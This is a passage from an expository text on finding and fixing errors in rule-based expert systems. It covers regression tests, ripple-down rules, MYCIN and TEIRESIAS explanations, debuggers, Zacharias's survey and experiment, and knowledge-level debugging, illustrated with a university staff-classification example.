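If no comparison tool exists for their language, maintainers can store regression tests and rerun them after each edit. Each test pairs an input with an output that somebody has approved. Suppose the university has tests for Ada and Ben. Rule 5 leaves Ada's labels unchanged and makes Ben Staff, as intended, so the tests reveal no problem.

A stored test for Cara can reveal the problem only if it compares her full list of labels with the approved list, Student and GraduateStudent. That comparison fails after the edit because Staff is new, but a test that only checks for the two approved labels still passes.

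A competency question is one that the knowledge base must be able to answer, such as "Which members count as staff?" Developers often write these questions before building an ontology and can reuse them as tests. The university could add the requirement "an enrolled member who teaches must be possible" and have a reasoner check it after every edit. This check would detect that rule 5 bans enrolled teachers, even if the knowledge base has no record about Cara and the ban causes no contradiction. But someone has to think of the requirement first, whereas a logical comparison can find the witness without it.

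### Ripple-down rules and their stored cases

Ripple-down rules make stored cases part of the editing process. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed the method after years of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early expert system for thyroid diagnosis. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* explains that experts are usually good at judging cases but poor at stating their knowledge in the abstract. An expert using the method is therefore asked for a new rule only when the system has handled a case wrongly.

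In the original form, the expert attaches an exception to the faulty rule instead of editing it. The exception applies only to cases that reach that rule, so it cannot affect cases handled elsewhere. The system also stores the case that prompted the exception as a "cornerstone case". If a later rule would change the conclusion for a cornerstone case, the expert has to approve the change or add a condition that prevents it.

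Later versions allow several conclusions for one case. A support page from PKS, a company that sells ripple-down software, shows how an unexpected combination can arise:

1. A rule gives comment A to any case in which *a* is 1.
2. An expert adds an exception that replaces A with B if *b* is 1. The stored case has *a*, *b* and *c* all equal to 1.
3. For a new case without *b*, the expert proposes replacing A with C if *c* is 1.

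The case stored in step 2 also has *c* equal to 1, so it would now receive both comments, B and C. The software displays this case before the expert finishes the new rule. The expert can accept both comments or add the condition "*b* is not 1", so that the stored case receives only B.

Rule 5 would trigger the same kind of warning if Cara were a cornerstone case. Someone who proposed the rule for Ben would see that it also classifies Cara as Staff, and could limit it to people who are not enrolled. If no stored case described an enrolled teacher, the software would give no warning.

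The method has worked in daily practice. In the early 1990s, St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used it for PEIRS, a system that added comments to laboratory results and grew to about 2,000 rules while in use. This is good evidence that experts can keep extending such a system themselves, but it doesn't show how often a new exception changed the conclusion for a kind of patient with no stored case.

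Because exceptions are local, the same policy may also end up in several branches. If the university later decided to count students who teach as staff, an expert might have to correct each branch separately, as cases turned up there that were still handled under the old policy.

Stored cases don't protect against plausible but wrong answers to unfamiliar cases. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to make a system detect when a case is beyond its competence and request help. A system that performs well would only occasionally warn that someone should check its output.

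## What run-time explanations and traces show and miss

When a conclusion looks wrong, a maintainer can run the case again and look at how the program reached it. Many engines can keep a trace, which is a record of the rules that fired or were tried in one run. Explanation programs turn traces into a form people can read. Checking a conclusion this way requires no constraints or stored answers, because the person reading the output decides whether the conclusion is wrong.

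### "Why" and "how" in MYCIN

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude its identity, then tried to establish whether their conditions held, often by using other rules. It also asked the physician for test results and other details.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN recorded this search as a "history tree". Each node represents a goal, such as finding the organism's category, and lists the rules MYCIN tried for it, whether each one succeeded, and which condition stopped those that failed.

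In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the physician to say whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. MYCIN displayed its current goal, which was to determine the organism's category, and the rule it was evaluating. Three of the rule's conditions already held. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule would give strong evidence that the organism belonged to Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN moved one level up the tree and displayed the rule that required the category to identify the organism.

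The HOW command let the physician move down MYCIN's reasoning tree. When the physician asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program showed the rule it had used. For the result of a staining test, it pointed to the physician's answer to question 11.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that MYCIN translated this "why" narrowly, as "In what rule does this goal appear, and what does that rule conclude?" MYCIN could not explain why a rule was true, because nobody had stored the justifications for the rules. A similar program at the university could tell a payroll clerk that it was asking about teaching because of rule 5 ("UniversityMember and Teacher give Staff"), but not why a university member who teaches should count as staff.

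### How TEIRESIAS turned a wrong diagnosis into a new rule

TEIRESIAS, the program that suggested forgotten conditions for MYCIN's rules, also used MYCIN's records to track down errors. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, works through one case. MYCIN had listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as likely causes of an infection. The expert objected to *Pseudomonas* and named two other bacteria that MYCIN should have listed. The session then went as follows:

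1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had concluded *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions was that the organism's category was unknown.
2. The expert accepted the rule, but replied that MYCIN should have concluded the category Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have concluded this category and marked the condition that had failed in each. The expert judged that neither should have fired, so a rule was missing.
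4. The expert typed a new rule, which concludes the category from the type of infection and the place where the sample was taken.
5. TEIRESIAS asked for the reason for the change, stored it with the rule and ran the patient's case again.

The new rule corrected all three errors. Once MYCIN had a category, Rule 184 no longer fired, and another rule used the category to infer the two missing bacteria. The new rule was one that Davis had deleted beforehand to create the fault, chosen because it would show many of the program's abilities. The case therefore shows how the method works, but not how often adding a single rule is enough.

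As with ripple-down rules, an expert using TEIRESIAS works from one concrete case, with all the facts and the program's reasoning on display. But focusing on one patient can make the new rule too specific. TEIRESIAS suggested a further condition about where the organism had entered the body and filled in this patient's value, the gut, which ensured that the rule would fire for this patient. Davis calls the value a plausible guess that may be too narrow.

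TEIRESIAS then tested the rule only on the patient whose case had prompted it. Davis admits that he considered a new rule's effect on the rest of the knowledge base "only briefly". Suwa and colleagues note that TEIRESIAS did not formally assess rules when people first entered them. Their own checker, built for ONCOCIN, could compare rules before any test case existed. EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of MYCIN, later compared its results with stored correct ones and explained any differences.

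A session of this kind could easily have produced rule 5. Under the four old rules, Ben has no label. An expert says Ben should be Staff, and the program finds no rule that concludes Staff and prompts the expert for one. The expert supplies rule 5, the program reruns Ben's case, and Staff appears, but nobody looks at Cara's record.

### Cases that nobody runs

A proof tree shows how one conclusion follows. The conclusion is at the top, with the rule that produced it and the statements that met the rule's conditions underneath, and so on down to the findings. Zacharias (2008), in *Tool Support for Finding and Preventing Faults in Rule Bases*, explains that most explanation programs start from such a tree, often with a sentence template for each rule. Cara's conclusions have these trees:

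- GraduateStudent, by rule 3
  - Student, by rule 1
    - UniversityMember (finding)
    - Enrolled (finding)
  - BSc (finding)
- Staff, by rule 5
  - UniversityMember (finding)
  - Teacher (finding)

Each tree is a correct derivation. A justification for the contradiction would include the ban on being both Student and Staff, but neither tree does. Someone reading only the tree for Staff would have no reason to suspect a contradiction.

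Someone also has to run a case like Cara's before a trace can show the clash. Suppose one person in 200 is both enrolled and a teacher, and the university tests its rules on randomly chosen records. The chance that 100 tests include no such person is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%. The university would need 598 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 6,000 if the clash also depended on an unrelated condition that one person in ten meets.

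Suwa and colleagues observe that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors. In an exercise by Zacharias, a program made 1,000 random changes, one at a time, to two small rule bases and their test queries. Almost half of the changes did not affect the query's answer, so anyone checking only that answer would have had no reason to open a trace in those cases.

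### Stepping through the engine's work

A proof tree exists only for a conclusion that the program has reached, so when a conclusion is missing, developers usually turn to a debugger. They set a breakpoint on a rule, the engine pauses when it reaches that rule, and they advance it one step at a time.

Debuggers for Prolog commonly describe each goal by four events. "Call" means that the engine starts trying to prove the goal, "succeed" that it has found a proof, "fail" that it has run out of ways to prove it, and "redo" that it has come back to look for another proof. Suppose a clerk forgets to enter Cara's BSc, and the maintainer wants to know why she is no longer a GraduateStudent:

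1. The engine calls GraduateStudent. Rule 3 needs Student and a BSc, so it calls Student.
2. Rule 1 needs UniversityMember and Enrolled. Both succeed, so Student succeeds.
3. The engine calls BSc, which fails.
4. It redoes Student in case another proof would help. There is none, so Student fails.
5. GraduateStudent fails.

The debugger reports that Student failed, although Cara is a student and the only problem is the missing degree. If rule 3 listed its conditions in the opposite order, it would mean the same, but the engine would fail at BSc and never try Student. An engine that works forwards from findings would not start from GraduateStudent.

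Zacharias, in *Rules as Simple Way to Model Knowledge*, objects that this forces developers to learn how the engine works, when rules were supposed to let them state what is true and leave the procedure to the program. The objection is weaker for rule bases that rely on order, such as the library's borrowing limits, because the engine stops at the first rule that fits and the maintainer has to understand the order in which it works.

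### A survey of rule developers

Zacharias also surveyed developers about the rule bases they had built, recruiting them mainly through mailing lists for users of rule systems. Sixty-four people answered most of the questions, and one set of answers was nonsensical. The median rule base had 120 rules, and the largest had 63,000.

| Answer | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Frequently met a missing result or a missing part of one | 60% |
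| Tested the rule base | 90% |
| Did regression testing | 31% |
| Used a graphical step-by-step debugger | 46% |
| Used a command-line step-by-step debugger | 37% |
| Used explanations for debugging | 23% |

Elsewhere, the thesis gives the first figure as 64%. Either way, most developers often faced errors for which an ordinary explanation has nothing to display. Few stored tests to rerun after each edit, which would at least have shown them when a conclusion had disappeared.

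Respondents rated debugging the worst of the eleven problems on the list. Of the 52 people who rated it, 28 called it an annoyance and another 12 said it had hindered development. Speed and the expressive power of the rule language, which had attracted much more academic interest, ranked far lower. Yet most respondents thought rule bases were easier to change and maintain than conventional programs. These opinions are compatible because finding out why a conclusion has vanished can take much longer than adding a rule.

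The respondents were volunteers and may not represent rule developers in general. Some also misunderstood the questions. Five said they used algorithmic debugging, in which a program locates an error by asking the user about intermediate results, but for three of them, Zacharias could find no such tool for the system they named. The answers about familiar tools are probably more reliable.

### Three projects in which rules were hard to debug

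Zacharias observed three projects that used the same rule language, F-logic, and the same inference engine. In the first, Online Forecast, a junior developer rebuilt a personnel reporting program at the carmaker Daimler as about 100 rules. Comparing the new program's reports with the old program's exposed errors in both. But many test queries returned no results, which gave the developer little help in finding the cause.

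In the second project, F-Verify, an experienced developer wrote 60 rules for detecting anomalies in other rule bases. The lack of testing and debugging tools slowed this work too, so inexperience does not fully explain the difficulty.

Project Halo provides the most detailed evidence. Six people trained in physics, chemistry or biology each spent about 100 hours turning textbook pages into rules. They spent more than 30% of that time using the testing and debugging tools, partly because some tests were slow enough to run overnight. One participant complained that "some rules cause problems in an inexplicable way". A chemist wrote 175 rules that worked individually but interfered with one another in ways she could not diagnose. She switched most of them off while she worked and had disabled all 175 by the end.

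Static checks could have found some of these interactions without a test case. Halo's users liked the simple checks built into the rule editor, which responded at once. Zacharias reports that they did not accept a separate tool with more complex checks because it took too long. Even a method that is better in principle has to be fast enough for developers to use it.

The evaluators concluded that only well-tested rules were good enough for answering new questions. The two physicists had the most success at this, but they had also written the fewest rules, 40 and 50, and their tests finished in seconds. One biologist wrote almost as many tests as active rules, yet that knowledge base answered very few questions. Testing may have helped, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the difference between fields.

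### An experiment with 112 planted faults

Zacharias built an "explorative" debugger that follows the logical connections between rules instead of the engine's steps. For any rule, it shows the rule's current conclusions, its unsatisfied conditions, and the other rules that could satisfy them. If a conclusion is missing, it displays a partial proof tree with the failed condition in red. It can also search for proofs that would succeed if a term were spelled slightly differently, so it could match "Profesor" with "Professor".

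An experiment compared this tool with a conventional step-by-step debugger. Two people did 112 debugging runs on two rule bases of five rules each. For each run, a program planted one random fault, such as a changed letter or two swapped terms, and chose which debugger the participant would use. It also replaced many words in the rule base with synonyms so that the participants could not find the fault by remembering the correct version.

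| | Step-by-step debugger | Explorative debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Faults identified correctly | 74% | 91% |
| Runs in which the participant gave up | 15% | 2% |
| Average time to identify a fault | 69 seconds | 41 seconds |

The times exclude runs in which a participant gave up, which probably makes the step-by-step debugger look faster than it was. The difference in time was statistically significant, but all 112 runs came from two people, which is much weaker evidence than one run each from 112 people. The planted faults may also have favoured the new tool, because two of the six kinds of change were adding a letter and removing one, and its search for similar spellings was good at finding those. Zacharias acknowledges that the result may not hold for larger rule bases, real faults or other users, and that it does not show which of the tool's features helped.

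Cases with no answer were often easier to solve than cases with a wrong answer, whichever debugger the participants used. When there was no answer, they could look for the point where the proof had failed, but when the answer was wrong, every step had succeeded. The hardest cases were those where each condition was satisfied by something, but nothing satisfied them all. For example, a rule might need a student with a PhD when the university's file contains students and people with PhDs, but nobody who is both.

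### Answering "why not?"

MYCIN could already answer some questions about missing conclusions. When a physician asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and named the condition that had failed. The rule required a round organism, and this one was rod-shaped. But Scott and colleagues also describe a physician who asked whether MYCIN had found out about a blood count. It had not, and the physician had to ask two more questions to trace the reason to a failed condition about the organism's identity.

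Later "why not" programs search for the cause automatically by looking for proofs that almost succeed. The difficulty is that many different changes would complete a proof. Suppose Dan is enrolled and has a BSc, but a clerk has left his membership blank. Rule 1 does not fire, so Dan is neither a Student nor a GraduateStudent. Any of these changes would make him a GraduateStudent:

- Enter Dan's membership.
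- Remove UniversityMember from the conditions of rule 1.
- Add a rule that Enrolled and a BSc give GraduateStudent.

Such programs usually give priority to the smallest change, on the assumption that competent programmers write rules that are nearly right. This is less likely to be true of beginners, and even a good programmer's rule base may be repairable by several different small changes. Zacharias found no "why not" systems in practical use in 2008, and suggests that they were hard to build, slow, and unproven on real errors.

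### Asking a person what is true

The program cannot tell which of Dan's repairs is right, but someone who knows Dan can. Poole and Mackworth, in *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, describe a method that uses this knowledge. The person only has to say whether particular statements are true in the world, and doesn't need to know how the engine works. For a true conclusion that the program has missed, the method is:

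1. Find a rule for the conclusion whose conditions are all true in the world. If there is none, a rule or fact for this conclusion is missing.
2. Otherwise, pick a condition that the program cannot prove, and repeat the search for that condition.

Dan really is a GraduateStudent. He meets both conditions of rule 3, Student and a BSc, but the program cannot prove Student. He also meets both conditions of rule 1, UniversityMember and Enrolled, but the program cannot prove UniversityMember. No rule concludes UniversityMember, so the method identifies Dan's membership as the missing fact, even though there is no proof to inspect.

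A false conclusion has a proof, so a person can find the faulty rule by working back through it. The person judges whether each condition of the last rule is true. If one is false, the search moves to the rule that concluded it. If all the conditions are true and the conclusion is false, the rule itself is wrong. In a house-wiring example, Poole and Mackworth trace the false conclusion that a lamp is lit through four rules, to one that names the wrong switch.

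This can expose a false rule that contradicts nothing, which static checks for contradictions cannot do. Gil is one of the university's agency lecturers, who are members but not staff. Suppose a further rule gives parking permits to Staff, and Gil receives one by mistake:

| Rule used | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff gives ParkingPermit | Is Gil on the staff? | no | Look at the rule that concluded Staff |
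| Rule 5 | Is Gil a member? | yes | Ask about the other condition |
| Rule 5 | Does Gil teach? | yes | Rule 5 is false |

Gil is a permitted input and doesn't violate any ban, so a solver would report no error. The trace doesn't mark the rule as false either, but it shows a person which statements to check for truth.

Somebody first has to notice that Gil should not have a permit. If the clerk asks for an explanation instead, the program can display that Gil is on the staff because Gil is a member who teaches. The derivation is valid and has the same form as Ben's, so it will convince anyone who does not know about the agency. Poole and Mackworth write that a good explanation should convince someone that there are no bugs, but here a clear explanation would do so while the bug was still there.

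The method also depends on correct replies. The university's registrar could easily answer the questions about Gil, but even an expert may find it difficult to judge some intermediate statements in a long chain of technical rules. Ehud Shapiro designed his original algorithmic debugger to keep the number of questions small. Zacharias still considers such tools too demanding to be a developer's only debugger, and objects that they prevent developers from following a hunch.

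### Recording the reason for a rule

If people record why they wrote a rule, a later reader can judge whether the reason still holds. One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently discolour developing teeth. A maintainer who wanted to change the age limit could not have learned its purpose from the trace. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that making this supporting knowledge explicit helps people understand and modify a system.

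William Swartout's XPLAIN, published in 1983, generated explanations from recorded design decisions. Swartout described the medical facts and general principles of treatment with the heart drug digitalis, and a program used them to write an advisory system, recording how each part followed from them. When the advisory system asked for a patient's calcium level, it could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely, whereas MYCIN could only have named the rule that needed the value.

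The author of the university's rule 5 might have noted that payroll employs everyone who teaches. Whoever arranged the first agency contract could then have seen that this would soon be false, before Gil had a record to test. But the note has to give a reason why the rule is true. The note TEIRESIAS stored records that MYCIN had failed to conclude a category and that Rule 184 had therefore misidentified the organism. It explains why someone added the rule, but gives no medical reason to believe it.
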